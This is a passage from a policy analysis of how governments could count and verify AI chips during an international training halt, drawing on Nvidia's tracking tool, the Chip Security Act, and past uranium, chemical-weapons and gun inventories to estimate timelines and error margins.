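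Nvidia has since weakened the case for calling this "infeasible" by putting a version into service. It announced the tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025, and on 30 November 2026 it said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. The tool is free, and more than 100,000 chips already use it, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Customers can use the results to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where.

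Those 100,000 chips are at most about 1.4 per cent of the Hoppers and Blackwells that Nvidia had shipped by October 2025. The new requirement should raise the number, but Nvidia has not said when it starts, which models it covers, or what will happen to companies that decline. The requirement leaves out neoclouds in the United States, where most of the computing power is. Nvidia also plans to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery, which suggests it doesn't consider the software sufficient.

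Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval to buy chips. Companies that want more chips have a strong reason to cooperate, so investigators would learn most from those that stopped cooperating.

### The Chip Security Act

Foster and the SIA disagree about the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. A bipartisan group brought a companion bill to the House of Representatives six days later. In early December 2026 the act was not yet law, but it was one of three chip bills that negotiators were considering for the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a Politico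 report of 3 December that Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had for the first time signalled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China. Chow (2026) reported in July, in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, that China objects to the effort.

The bill would let the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including on-site audits, company attestations and location signals, and would not require signal delay. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the department a year to require a mechanism, up from six months in the original bill, and a year to make companies report chips whose location they could not confirm. Stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four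 years after the bill became law.

The bill's main duty covers any controlled chip that is "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred to or within a foreign country". That clause doesn't specify a date of manufacture, so the bill could reach some chips sold before it took effect, but only if somebody later moved or resold them. If the owner of an H100 that arrived in Malaysia in 2024 sold it to another Malaysian company in 2028, the duty would seem to apply. Like CNAS's proposed notification duty, the clause would miss chips that stayed in the same rack and chips that never left the United States.

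Section 6(c) might cover chips exported years ago. As drafted, it would allow but not require the Commerce Department to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, wants to make the record compulsory because it could later help to verify a treaty. The department would have to decide whether "exported" includes the older chips. If it decided that it does, the department would still have to get the information from their present holders.

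Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, with a check before the chip could connect. Because the rule would govern use rather than sale, Congress could apply it to old chips and to chips inside the United States. Owners who complied would have to identify themselves to get a licence. But an H100 would still start up without a licence, because Nvidia did not build it to check for one.

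## Judging whether the count is complete

After taking declarations, inspecting sites and searching for hidden ones, officials would have to decide whether they had found all the chips that mattered. They could start with the number of chips made by a fixed date, then subtract those scrapped by then and those that inspectors had verified at declared sites. Nuclear inspectors do a similar calculation for uranium and call the remainder "material unaccounted for".

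### A balance for the end of 2025

The balance below is for 31 December 2025. The total and the large companies' holdings are Epoch AI estimates, and the table marks the numbers assumed for the example. The example also assumes that inspectors confirm everything the large companies are thought to own.

| Entry | H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Made and sold | 20.0 million | Epoch AI |
| Scrapped | −0.4 million | Assumed |
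| Verified at the five hyperscalers | −14.2 million | Epoch AI's 71 per cent share |
| Verified at CoreWeave and xAI | −1.4 million | Epoch AI |
| Verified at all other declared sites | −3.5 million | Assumed |
| Unaccounted for | 0.5 million | Remainder |

The remaining half a million is only 2.5 per cent of the total, so a small error in the total would change it a lot. If the true total is 5 per cent higher, the remainder rises to 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If the true total is 5 per cent lower, officials have verified or written off half a million more than chipmakers produced. Epoch AI has already corrected one error of about this size, when it found that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice.

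A million H100-equivalents could form 100 clusters of 10,000, each able to reach the limit of 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months at the rate the MIRI draft assumes. A cluster of 3,200 could exceed it in a year. To know the number missing from the count to within 3,200, officials would need a total accurate to 0.016 per cent, far closer than any estimate based on revenue and prices.

Weeks or months can pass between a recorded sale and the day the chips start running in a data centre. At the average rate for 2025, one month's deliveries came to roughly a million H100-equivalents, so timing alone could make the count wrong by that much. Officials would have to count chips at server factories and in transit on the same date. Otherwise, a shipment that had left one list but not yet joined the next would look stolen.

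A stricter test would require the balance to give officials a 95 per cent chance of noticing a hidden stock and at most a 5 per cent chance of wrongly accusing an honest holder. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the hidden stock must then be at least 3.3 times the standard error of the balance. If a 5 per cent error in the total is taken as two standard errors, one standard error is 500,000, and officials could reliably detect only a hidden stock of more than about 1.6 million. To detect 3,200, they would need a standard error below 1,000.

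### Matching serial numbers

With the makers' shipping records, officials could check chips individually instead of subtracting one total from another. They would list every serial number shipped, then cross off the chips with acceptable proof of scrapping and those that inspectors had identified in person. The remaining entries would each give a chip's model, shipping date and first buyer. A mistake about one chip would affect only that entry, whereas a wrong price in a revenue model changes the estimate for a whole product line.

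Most errors in copying serial numbers could be corrected. If inspectors misread one serial number in a thousand across 20 million chips, 20,000 chips would appear to be missing. But the inspectors' readings would also contain about 20,000 numbers that matched no shipping record. Most of these would differ from a missing chip's number by a digit or two, so a computer could match them to the missing chips.

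Officials could also sort the unaccounted-for chips by risk, which a single total would not show. Suppose 50,000 chips were still missing. If 45,000 had gone to hyperscalers, a few at a time over four years, most of those probably failed and were thrown away. If the other 5,000 had all gone to one trading company within six weeks, investigators would have to treat them as a possible cluster.

Checking serial numbers would not expose chips with false proof of scrapping. It would also miss chips that a factory left out of its records, although deliveries of memory and packaging might reveal those. Comparing the serial numbers of chips made with those of chips found or scrapped might therefore rule out a dangerous number of missing chips, but only if the makers' records were complete and accurate, inspectors reached nearly every holder, and officials accepted few scrap claims without verifying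 them.

Governments have faced this problem before with uranium, chemical weapons and guns. In the four cases below, officials began a full inventory only after most of the items existed, and the surviving records varied widely in quality.

### South Africa's uranium

In the early 1990s the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites under international treaties, was starting to expect declarations to be complete as well as correct. Its inspectors had concentrated on whether declared material was where it should be, while Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. A former inspector recalls the change in an interview on a training site run by PNNL, an American national laboratory: "Correctness is not good enough, completeness is where we need to go."

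South Africa was one of the first countries to face the new test. It signed an inspection agreement in September 1991 and submitted a list of its nuclear material the following month. It had secretly built six atomic bombs, but by then it had dismantled them and melted down the highly enriched uranium. The list included the uranium but not the bombs, and the treaty did not require South Africa to reveal weapons it no longer had.

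The inspectors were lucky that many of South Africa's records went back to the mid-1970s (IAEA, *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities*, 1992), because agreements of this kind require states to keep them for only five years. South Africa first offered the operating records of one closed enrichment plant. The inspectors wanted more, and obtained accounts for two plants, import figures and the closed plant's electricity use since 1980.

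They used these records to calculate a balance for uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb. Enrichment concentrates uranium-235 without creating any, so the amount fed into a plant should equal the total in the enriched product, the depleted leftovers and any losses. Neither plant's figures balanced. The operator of the closed plant, which had made the bomb material, had measured the enriched uranium carefully but had no formal system for measuring the leftovers, which it considered almost worthless.

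In September 1992 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that South Africa's list was incomplete. Its team had been allowed to visit every place it asked to see. One was Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert, where the team found a metal building that its hosts called a workshop and store, and saw no evidence of nuclear testing. In March 1993 South Africa's president announced that the country had once had nuclear weapons, and the IAEA learned that Vastrap had two shafts dug for underground tests. Inspectors had already suspected a weapons programme because of the large stock of weapons-grade metal, but did not mention one in their report.

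After the announcement, South Africa gave the inspectors much more help. They examined thousands more records and learned about chemical losses specific to the closed plant. IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concluded that the plant's output was consistent with the uranium fed into it, allowing for normal uncertainty. By then the agency had carried out 22 inspection missions in less than two years. It still had not explained the discrepancy at the other plant, which produced uranium for power stations and had a lower priority.

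Some questions could no longer be answered. South Africa had finished destroying its classified weapons papers the day before the announcement, and nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into experimental devices. But logbooks for the individual bombs survived, and the IAEA found that identification numbers on the remaining parts matched those in the logbooks.

Outsiders could not check the balance because the agency did not publish the quantities. Cochran (1993), in *High-Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, estimated that South Africa had 731 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, give or take 24, enough for 12 bombs of the Hiroshima type. He also found an inventory difference large enough for two more bombs. An independent expert and the official inspectors, writing within weeks of each other, could therefore give the public rather different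 impressions of how well the records balanced.

### Iraq's weapons

Iraq is the best-known case of officials mistaking a gap in the records for a hidden stock. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical, biological and long-range missile programmes and destroy the weapons under supervision. Iraq declared some of the weapons, but that summer it secretly destroyed many others and kept few records of what it had destroyed.

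The inspectors spent years trying to reconstruct the missing stock from import documents, interviews and the remains of destroyed weapons. They did best with missiles. Iraq had bought 819 Scud missiles from the Soviet Union, which knew how many it had delivered, and by late 1997 the inspectors had accounted for all but two. They had much more trouble with chemical and biological agents, which Iraq had made itself and which leave little to count once poured away.

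Iraq cooperated poorly for most of this period. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then handed over more than half a million pages of documents and admitted for the first time that it had loaded biological agents into bombs and missile warheads. Inspectors left in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002.

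An Iraqi air force document revealed one of the largest remaining gaps. Iraq had declared that it used 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but the document recorded about 13,000. The chief UN inspector, Hans Blix, told the Security Council in January 2003 that the missing 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. In February he warned that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", but said he could not exclude the possibility.

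The United States and its allies invaded in March, citing hidden weapons as a main reason. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that then searched the country, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. But the New York Times reported in 2014 that American and Iraqi troops had found roughly 5,000 chemical munitions, all made before 1991 and many of them corroded. These leftovers did not confirm the suspicion that Iraq was hiding an active arsenal.

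### Syria's chemical weapons

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under Bashar al-Assad, after a nerve gas attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. It declared 27 production facilities and a stock of chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verified that all 27 facilities were destroyed, and other countries destroyed the chemicals that Syria shipped out in 2014.

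Syria's chemical weapons declaration was wrong, and the inspectors suspected this almost from the start. They have listed 26 problems with it since 2014 and resolved only seven, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The others involve large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria may never have declared. In May 2026, after more than 12 years of work, the OPCW still could not call the declaration accurate and complete.

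Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors in. Assad had declared 26 sites, and the inspectors had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved. They visited more than 20 of these others, took samples and interviewed former weapons experts. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals and equipment. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta. Syria's representative told the Security Council that his government had given inspectors more than 60,000 pages of documents.

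Syria then amended its declaration to add a production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents, according to the state news agency's *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (Hammoud, 2026). *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reports that inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August.

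Even with a willing government, the work has been slow and incomplete. Inspectors made their first big find 14 months after they began visiting the extra sites. They had to leave the country in March 2026 because of threats, and resumed work some weeks later. At one location near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared after somebody reported them to the OPCW, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. France warned the Security Council in June that the discoveries were "only just beginning" to reveal the hidden programme.

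The political argument also continued after the finds. Britain's delegate called them further proof that Assad had deceived the world, according to Global Issues, while Russia's delegate questioned how quickly the OPCW seemed to be assigning blame and said the organization had "long ago compromised itself".

### New Zealand's guns

New Zealand banned most semi-automatic firearms in April 2019, a month after a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. The police offered to buy the banned guns until 20 December and promised not to prosecute people who handed in illegal ones. Of the four cases, this is the closest to a count of privately owned chips, because the guns were factory-made and spread among many owners who had mostly bought them legally.

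The police had no list of most of the guns, because the old law had licensed owners rather than registering each weapon. They estimated how many guns of all kinds were in the country and multiplied that by the share they thought the ban covered, which gave a range of about 55,000 to 240,000 banned guns. By February 2020, owners had handed in 61,332 guns or had them modified to comply with the law, according to *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* (2020), a report by New Zealand's Office of the Auditor-General. That could be nearly all of the banned guns or about a quarter of them.

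The auditors had planned to judge the scheme partly by whether the number fell within the police's range. It did, but the range was so wide that this test was easy to pass. An economic consultancy advised the police that even a large investment in better estimates would leave confidence in them low. Import categories did not match the new law, and owners could make a legal gun illegal, or a banned gun legal, by changing a part.

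Results were much clearer for military-style semi-automatics, which required a special endorsement on the owner's licence and were the one category the police had recorded gun by gun. The records listed up to 15,037 of them. By late February 2020, owners had handed in 10,009, the police were processing another 4,211, and 817 records were still open. The police had accounted for 95 per cent within about ten months of the ban, and they knew which records to follow up.

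Some of the 817 may never have been missing. Owners had legally kept some guns while waiting for modifications, and other entries were out of date or wrong. New Zealand Police's *Progress in addressing audit findings from the 2020 firearms buy-back and amnesty* reports that, after some sales, staff added the gun to the buyer's licence without removing it from the seller's. The police later followed every lead on recorded guns that owners had not handed in, but gave up trying to improve the estimate for the rest. They turned instead to a new registry, which they expected to complete in 2028, nine years after the ban.

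### Does cooperation matter more than technique?

Syria is the strongest evidence that cooperation matters more than technical ability. The OPCW had skilled inspectors and laboratories throughout, but could not resolve its main questions in a decade under Assad. Within 17 months of the change of government, inspectors found hidden bombs using ordinary methods, such as visiting buildings, reading documents and interviewing the people who had run the programme.

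But the Syrian officials who cooperated were not the ones who had hidden the weapons, so the new government could blame its predecessor for everything the inspectors found. A government that had hidden its own AI chips would have to admit to its own cheating, so Syria is a poor guide to how much it would reveal.

South Africa is a better comparison, since the government that disclosed its nuclear bombs was the same one that had kept them secret. In 1992 it opened every site the inspectors asked to see, but it still kept the bombs secret for another six months. The inspectors could ask to visit only places they already had some reason to suspect. The head of South Africa's atomic energy corporation later explained that the government had feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq.

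Technical methods were useful mainly for showing that something was wrong. In South Africa, inspectors used the uranium balance to decide where to look in the records. In Syria, samples that inspectors took from buried barrels in August 2025 and January 2026 contained two chemical warfare agents. Neither method could explain what had happened, so inspectors also needed documents and people.

In New Zealand, most gun owners who dealt with the police seem to have cooperated willingly, and 93 per cent of those surveyed at collection events were positive about the experience. Yet the police could not tell whether they had collected most of the banned guns, because they had no list to check them against. Similarly, Iraq could not prove in 2003 that it had destroyed weapons in 1991, even where it was telling the truth. Cooperation helps inspectors find what exists, but they need records made at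 the time to conclude that there is nothing left to find.

For chips, this is another reason to secure the makers' and distributors' records first, even if negotiations over access to data centres take longer.

### What a gap in the records proves

The four cases differ on whether a gap means somebody is hiding something. In Iraq, poor paperwork explained most of the missing bombs. In South Africa, better records removed most of the discrepancy at the plant that made the bomb material. In Syria, the inspectors were right to suspect hidden weapons. In New Zealand, many of the open cases had innocent explanations, but nobody knows about the guns that never had a record.

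A gap is evidence of cheating only to the extent that cheating makes a gap more likely. As an invented example, suppose officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that a state is hiding chips, and that a state hiding chips would always show a gap. If records are so poor that 80 per cent of honest states would show one too, finding a gap raises the chance of cheating only to 24 per cent. If records are good enough that only 5 per cent of honest states would show one, a gap raises it to 83 per cent. Iraq's missing bombs were weak evidence of cheating because Iraq had used the bombs in an eight-year war with Iran, and its records would probably have been inconsistent even if it had hidden nothing.

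The same reasoning applies to the balance for the end of 2025. The estimated total may be wrong by a million H100-equivalents, so officials would expect a large remainder even if nobody was cheating. They could not reasonably punish a country because its count fell half a million short of the estimate. But if a company could not produce 5,000 chips that it had bought, and officials had the serial numbers, they could reasonably demand an explanation.

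Inspectors also have to avoid the opposite mistake of dismissing every gap as bad bookkeeping, which an official might be tempted to do after Iraq. That would have been wrong in Syria, where inspectors kept their questions open for years without claiming to know the answer. That approach takes time, and a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could break a halt within months, so governments might have to act while a gap still had several plausible explanations.

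A number is also not enough on its own, because other governments must accept it. Scher and colleagues want each party to a halt to be able to verify compliance "to their satisfaction". Russia's response to the finds in Syria suggests how hard that can be when a government distrusts the inspectors, even if the inspectors have found the weapons.

### How chips differ

Inspectors counting chips would have one large advantage over those in all four cases, because few companies design and make chips. In South Africa, inspectors had to judge the country's production from its own records. For Nvidia's chips in China, inspectors could use the records of American and Taiwanese companies, as inspectors in Iraq used the supplier's records for Soviet missiles. They would have no such independent source for most chips that China makes and uses itself.

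The other advantage is that chips have serial numbers, so officials can match a particular H100 to a particular shipment, whereas they can't tell one litre of nerve agent from another. New Zealand accounted for most of the guns it had listed individually, and the AI chip industry has, in principle, a similar record of almost every chip it has sold.

Chips also lose value quickly, though this helps less than it might seem. Epoch AI puts their typical life at three to six years, whereas inspectors in Syria found bombs of types used almost a decade earlier. Assuming a fifth of a hidden stock of 10,000 H100s failed each year, about 3,300 would still work after five years, barely enough to exceed a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP in another year. But the owner could have exceeded that limit in the first four months with the full stock. Even if nobody would pay much for an old chip, it performs as many operations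 per second as when it was new, and better training methods would let its owner do more with those operations.

The biggest disadvantage is the number of chips. South Africa had enough highly enriched uranium for about a dozen bombs, and New Zealand had about 15,000 individually recorded guns, of which 817, or 5.4 per cent, remained unresolved. At the same rate, about 1.1 million of 20 million chips would remain unresolved. Police could telephone the owners of 817 guns, but working through a million chips in the same way would take years or a great deal of automation.

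Chips are also easy to move and leave no residue. South Africa's enrichment plant stayed in place, and its electricity records helped inspectors check how much it had produced. In Syria, laboratories could still identify chemical warfare agents in deteriorated barrels. Inspectors who reached a server room after it was emptied might find unusual cooling and a large power supply, which would suggest it had held a cluster, but no laboratory test could establish whether it had held 1,000 H100s or 5,000.

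Finally, the chips have different kinds of owners. Inspectors could audit the five hyperscalers much as they audited South Africa's atomic energy corporation, because these are a few large organisations with detailed books. The remaining owners are more like New Zealand's gun owners, with no single official who can hand over documents covering all of them, but also none who can order them all to lie.

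Officials would therefore probably have to report separately on different parts of the stock. They might be able to report that every Nvidia chip shipped to a hyperscaler was either present or credibly shown to have been scrapped. For smaller owners, they might report only that they had found no sign of a cluster above a stated size, much as the IAEA reported in 1992 that it had no evidence that South Africa's list was incomplete. The IAEA was right about the uranium, but its inspectors had visited a nuclear test site without finding the shafts.

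## How long the count takes, and what a late start costs

Inspectors needed almost two years to settle the main questions about South Africa's uranium, and inspections of Syria's chemical weapons have gone on for more than twelve years. A count of AI chips would have to go much faster, because 10,000 hidden H100s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months. Scher and colleagues would therefore start with the largest clusters, which could be used to break a halt soonest and are the easiest to find.

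### MIRI's timetable

The table shows the date by which clusters of each size should be registered and the methods that Scher and colleagues rate as very useful to a country's own authorities at that size.

| Deadline | Clusters above (H100-equivalents) | Methods rated very useful |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 10,000 | Compulsory reporting, sales records, inspections, interviews, satellite and aerial images |
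| Day 10 | 1,000 | Compulsory reporting, sales records, inspections, interviews |
| Day 100 | 100 | Compulsory reporting, inspections, interviews, payments to owners, sting operations, black-market monitoring |
| Year 2 | 16 | Compulsory reporting, payments to owners, sting operations, black-market monitoring |
| Never | Single chips | None |

On day 1, officials go to the major data centres to stop anyone removing chips, while aircraft watch for suspicious movements. Most of these data centres can keep running existing models on site. Over the next nine days, officials question server makers and their sales networks, and foreign inspectors investigate places that use unusual amounts of power. By day 100, officials have extended the search to start-ups and research organisations, and are moving clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips into monitored buildings.

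Scher and colleagues' rating of sales records drops to "somewhat useful" for clusters of 100 chips, and their rating of inspections and interviews drops to the same level at 16. That leaves the smallest clusters to methods that work only if the owner comes forward or the police catch someone buying or selling. For foreign inspectors, they rate sales records as very useful at every cluster size, probably because inspectors would use the records to spot-check a state's register rather than to find a particular server.

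The two-year stage conflicts with the treaty text. Article V gives each state 120 days to locate, inventory and consolidate every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, so a state that took the full two years could be in breach for about 20 months. The notes to the article also suggest a slower start, with 10 days for clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 days for those above 10,000. The same alternative appears in the version of Article V on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence. Both versions say that working in stages may give states more opportunity to hide chips.

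### Would most chips be registered early?

Scher and colleagues expect officials to secure most chips within days, though most clusters would take much longer to find. They assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few very large clusters account for much of the total. They fitted the distribution to the catalogue of clusters that Pilz and colleagues compiled from public sources.

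The result depends on how much more numerous small clusters are than large ones. Suppose clusters range from 16 to a million H100-equivalents. If there are four times as many clusters above 1,000 as above 10,000, and the same ratio holds for every tenfold drop in size, 85 per cent of the chips are in clusters due on day 1. If the ratio is ten, the share falls to 42 per cent, and if it is sixteen, to 18 per cent. At a ratio of sixteen, a third of the chips would still be unregistered after day 100.

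The catalogue is a poor guide to this ratio. Pilz and colleagues included a system only if it had at least 1 per cent of the performance of the world's leading system when it started running. In March 2025 the leading system had 200,000 chips, so a new cluster needed about 2,000 to qualify. Some older entries are smaller, but for recent clusters the curve below 2,000 is an extrapolation. The catalogue's coverage is also uneven. It has about 43 per cent of Meta's computing power and 10 per cent of Amazon's, less than 4 per cent of Google's TPUs, and about 2 per cent of the chips Nvidia designed for sale in China. A distribution fitted to the catalogue is therefore least informative about China, the country American officials would most want to check.

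Data that do not depend on the curve provide better support for early registration. By September 2026, Epoch AI had found an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power at just 86 sites. Even if the stock had not grown since the end of 2025, those sites would average about 100,000 H100-equivalents each. Epoch AI also estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, and a company with millions of chips is likely to keep most of them in large buildings. Officials could therefore probably register more than half of the stock within weeks. Neither figure helps to estimate how many clusters of 50 or 500 chips exist, and that number determines how long the last two stages would take.

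### The deadlines and the time needed to train

Scher and colleagues give no separate evidence for the day counts, but each deadline closely matches the time the smallest cluster in that stage would need to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A larger cluster in the same stage would reach the limit sooner.

| Deadline | Smallest cluster due | Its time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Largest cluster due at this stage | Banned runs that one could finish by the deadline |
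|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 10,000 | 1.2 days | About 1 million | 85 |
| Day 10 | 1,000 | 12 days | 10,000 | 8 |
| Day 100 | 100 | 117 days | 1,000 | 8 |
| Year 2 | 16 | 2 years | 100 | 6 |

The last column assumes that the owner ignores the halt and starts a new run on day 1. An owner already halfway through a run would need only half the time to finish it. So even if every state met every deadline, a hidden owner could still violate a 10²⁴ limit before officials arrived, though the timetable would limit how many times.

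The draft's dispute procedure is also slow by this measure. A state that suspects another of cheating must first notify that state, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and 5 days to explain itself. A cluster of 10,000 chips could finish a banned run before the acknowledgement was due.

The same deadlines leave much more room if the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP. A cluster of 10,000 chips would need 117 days to reach that limit, and officials are due to find it by day 10. A cluster of 1,000 would need about three years, and its deadline is day 100. Only the largest sites could exceed the limit within days, and officials already know where most of those are. If states could tolerate the higher limit, they could take ten times as long as most of the deadlines allow and still find the clusters in time.

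### Starting from nothing

Scher and colleagues assume that, before the treaty takes effect, each state will have begun monitoring the location of clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents, prepared buildings to receive relocated chips, and trained its staff. The first two deadlines are therefore mainly for putting known sites under guard. The notes to Article V allow "days or weeks" for finding large data centres.

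Without that preparation, officials who ordered a halt at the end of 2026 would begin by freezing deliveries and telling every firm in the supply chain to keep its records. They could immediately send teams to the large sites on public lists and to the addresses that hyperscalers supplied. To find the remaining chips, they would first need the makers' shipping records, then the distributors' records, and then time to match both against declarations. Getting the makers' records might take two weeks and the other steps six, but these figures are guesses and probably optimistic. Eighteen months after officials visited Megaspeed, they had published no reconciled count for that one company.

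Visits would take longer than paperwork. At the end of 2025, owners outside the large known companies had about 3 million H100-equivalents. If their holdings grew 2.6-fold in 2026, they now have 7.8 million. The table shows how long the visits would take if governments found 300 inspectors who worked in pairs, with each pair visiting one site per working day. That is fifty times the number of export control officers BIS had in East, South and Southeast Asia in 2025.

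| Clusters above | MIRI's deadline | Starting from nothing | Most sites to visit | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1 to 4 weeks | 780 | MIRI's "days or weeks"; public lists of large sites |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | About 4 months | 7,800 | Judgement: 8 weeks for records, then 10 weeks of visits |
| 100 | Day 100 | About 2½ years | 78,000 | Judgement: 2 more years of visits with the same staff |
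| 16 | Year 2 | No credible date | 490,000 | More than 12 years of visits at the same rate |

The numbers of sites are upper limits, calculated as if all of these owners' chips were in clusters of the smallest size for that row. Sampling would also save many visits to honest owners, although officials would not know at first who was honest. But the schedule depends on every country with chips cooperating and on inspectors never needing a second visit.

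More staff would help greatly with small clusters, since 3,000 inspectors could do in ten weeks what 300 do in two years. They would help much less with clusters of 1,000 to 10,000 chips, because nobody can visit a site until the records show where it might be. During the four months this stage takes, a hidden cluster of just under 10,000 chips could complete about a hundred training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, or one of 10²⁶. If officials met MIRI's deadline of day 10, the cluster could complete less than a tenth of the 10²⁶ run. Under the looser limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, tracking chips before the halt could therefore determine whether officials reach such a cluster before it breaks the halt.

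### Freezing deliveries first

Manufacturers would go on shipping chips while officials counted. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), estimates that 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the past year. At that rate, the stock would be 30 per cent larger after 100 days (2.6^(100/365) ≈ 1.30) and almost seven times as large after two years.

The 100-day figure does not depend much on the growth rate. It is 39 per cent at the 3.3-fold annual growth that Epoch AI estimated for the years since 2022. If deliveries instead held at their pace on the day the halt began, it would be 26 per cent. With a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents, near the middle of the range projected for the end of 2026, that pace would be about 130,000 a day, roughly forty times the 3,200 that could break a 10²⁶ limit within a year.

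Many of the newest chips would also not be installed yet. If installation takes three months, about a fifth of all chips would be between the factory and a working rack when the halt began. These would be the easiest chips to redirect, since taking them wouldn't disrupt any running service. They would also be among the easiest to freeze, because server factories, freight companies and warehouses would have current paperwork for them.

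Under the production rules that Scher and colleagues propose, a factory must stop making chips until inspectors have set up tracking there. If no tracking existed beforehand, every factory would have to stop. Governments could do less damage by letting the factories run and holding the finished chips in sealed storage, where inspectors could count them. Either way, the freeze has to cover resale as well as new sales. The draft requires 14 days' notice and official approval before anyone moves AI chips.

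At Nvidia's 2025 pace, a 100-day freeze on deliveries would delay about $40 billion of its data centre sales. Companies would lobby for exemptions, and might have good arguments when the chips were for hospitals or for running permitted models. Exemptions would be safest for sites where inspectors were already present.

The order might also be slow to reach every company. Nvidia may not have told its server makers to stop supplying Megaspeed, which was only one customer. A general freeze would involve every designer, assembler, distributor and reseller, so officials should expect some chips to keep moving for weeks after it began.

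### What a late start loses

A halt is unlikely to come as a surprise, because governments would have to negotiate it and legislators would debate it. Owners would have months to decide what to do with their hardware. A crew that unplugged and loaded 50 eight-chip servers a day could empty a site of 5,000 H100s in 13 days. Nobody knows how many owners would try this, but soon after the November 2026 export rule, some data centre operators in Southeast Asia were looking for buyers for their Nvidia chips.

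A published timetable gives owners a reason to split up clusters. An owner with 5,000 chips in one place is due on day 10. If the owner divides them among 51 buildings, each lot has fewer than 100 chips and is not due until the second year. Scher and colleagues forbid states to break up clusters for this purpose, but officials could enforce the ban only if they knew the original cluster had existed. If they already had its address, they could ask where the chips went. Otherwise, they might see 51 small sites with no apparent connection, or no sites at all.

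Records disappear more predictably. US rules require firms to keep export records for five years, so each month of delay lets them discard another month of records. By December 2028, firms could lawfully have discarded most records of exports from 2022 and 2023, when designers sold about 1.6 million H100-equivalents worldwide. Files are lost much sooner when resellers close, and employees who remember deliveries move to other jobs.

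Training time is harder to estimate. An inspector could learn to read serial numbers in a few days, but would need longer to learn to recognise false accounts or judge whether a room's cooling matched the machines in it. Scher and colleagues want staff trained before the treaty starts, but don't estimate how long that would take. They also want tamper-proof cameras and devices that limit how much data can leave a cluster. If AI companies installed these in advance, the first inspectors could check them rather than install them.

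Delay also makes the standard harder to meet. The stock is growing 2.6-fold a year, while the computing power needed for a given level of AI ability has been falling about threefold a year. If both trends continue for another year, the world's chips could form about eight times as many clusters capable of the same dangerous training run, so the share of chips a count could safely miss would fall to about an eighth of what it is now.

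### Preparations that would shorten the count

An order to keep sales records should come first, because it protects evidence that no later effort could replace. It would extend the five-year rule, cover domestic sales, and require firms that close to hand over their files. The evidence for it comes from past weapons inspections, not from any trial with chips. South Africa's old records let inspectors check its uranium accounts, while Iraq had too few records to prove that it had destroyed its weapons. The cost would be mostly storage and some legal work. The order would also give little warning of a halt, since tax and export officials routinely issue similar orders.

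The next most useful step would be for every maker to prepare a list of the serial numbers it has shipped, with the model, date and first buyer. At 100 characters per chip, a list of 20 million chips would be about two gigabytes. Makers should already have most of this information, but Nvidia's count of its sales to Megaspeed was 50,000 too low, so officials should test the lists before relying on them. The best evidence of such a list's value comes from New Zealand, where police accounted for 95 per cent of individually recorded guns in about ten months but still do not know how many unrecorded ones they missed. For chips, a ready list could remove several of the eight weeks allowed for records in the schedule above. Scher and colleagues see another benefit, because they think technicians could add secure monitoring hardware to existing chips in one to two years only if officials are already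 tracking them.

Makers will object that the list reveals their customers. They could deposit an encrypted copy with a court or another trusted body, to be opened only after a halt. That would protect the information, but officials could not find errors in advance unless they could test a sample.

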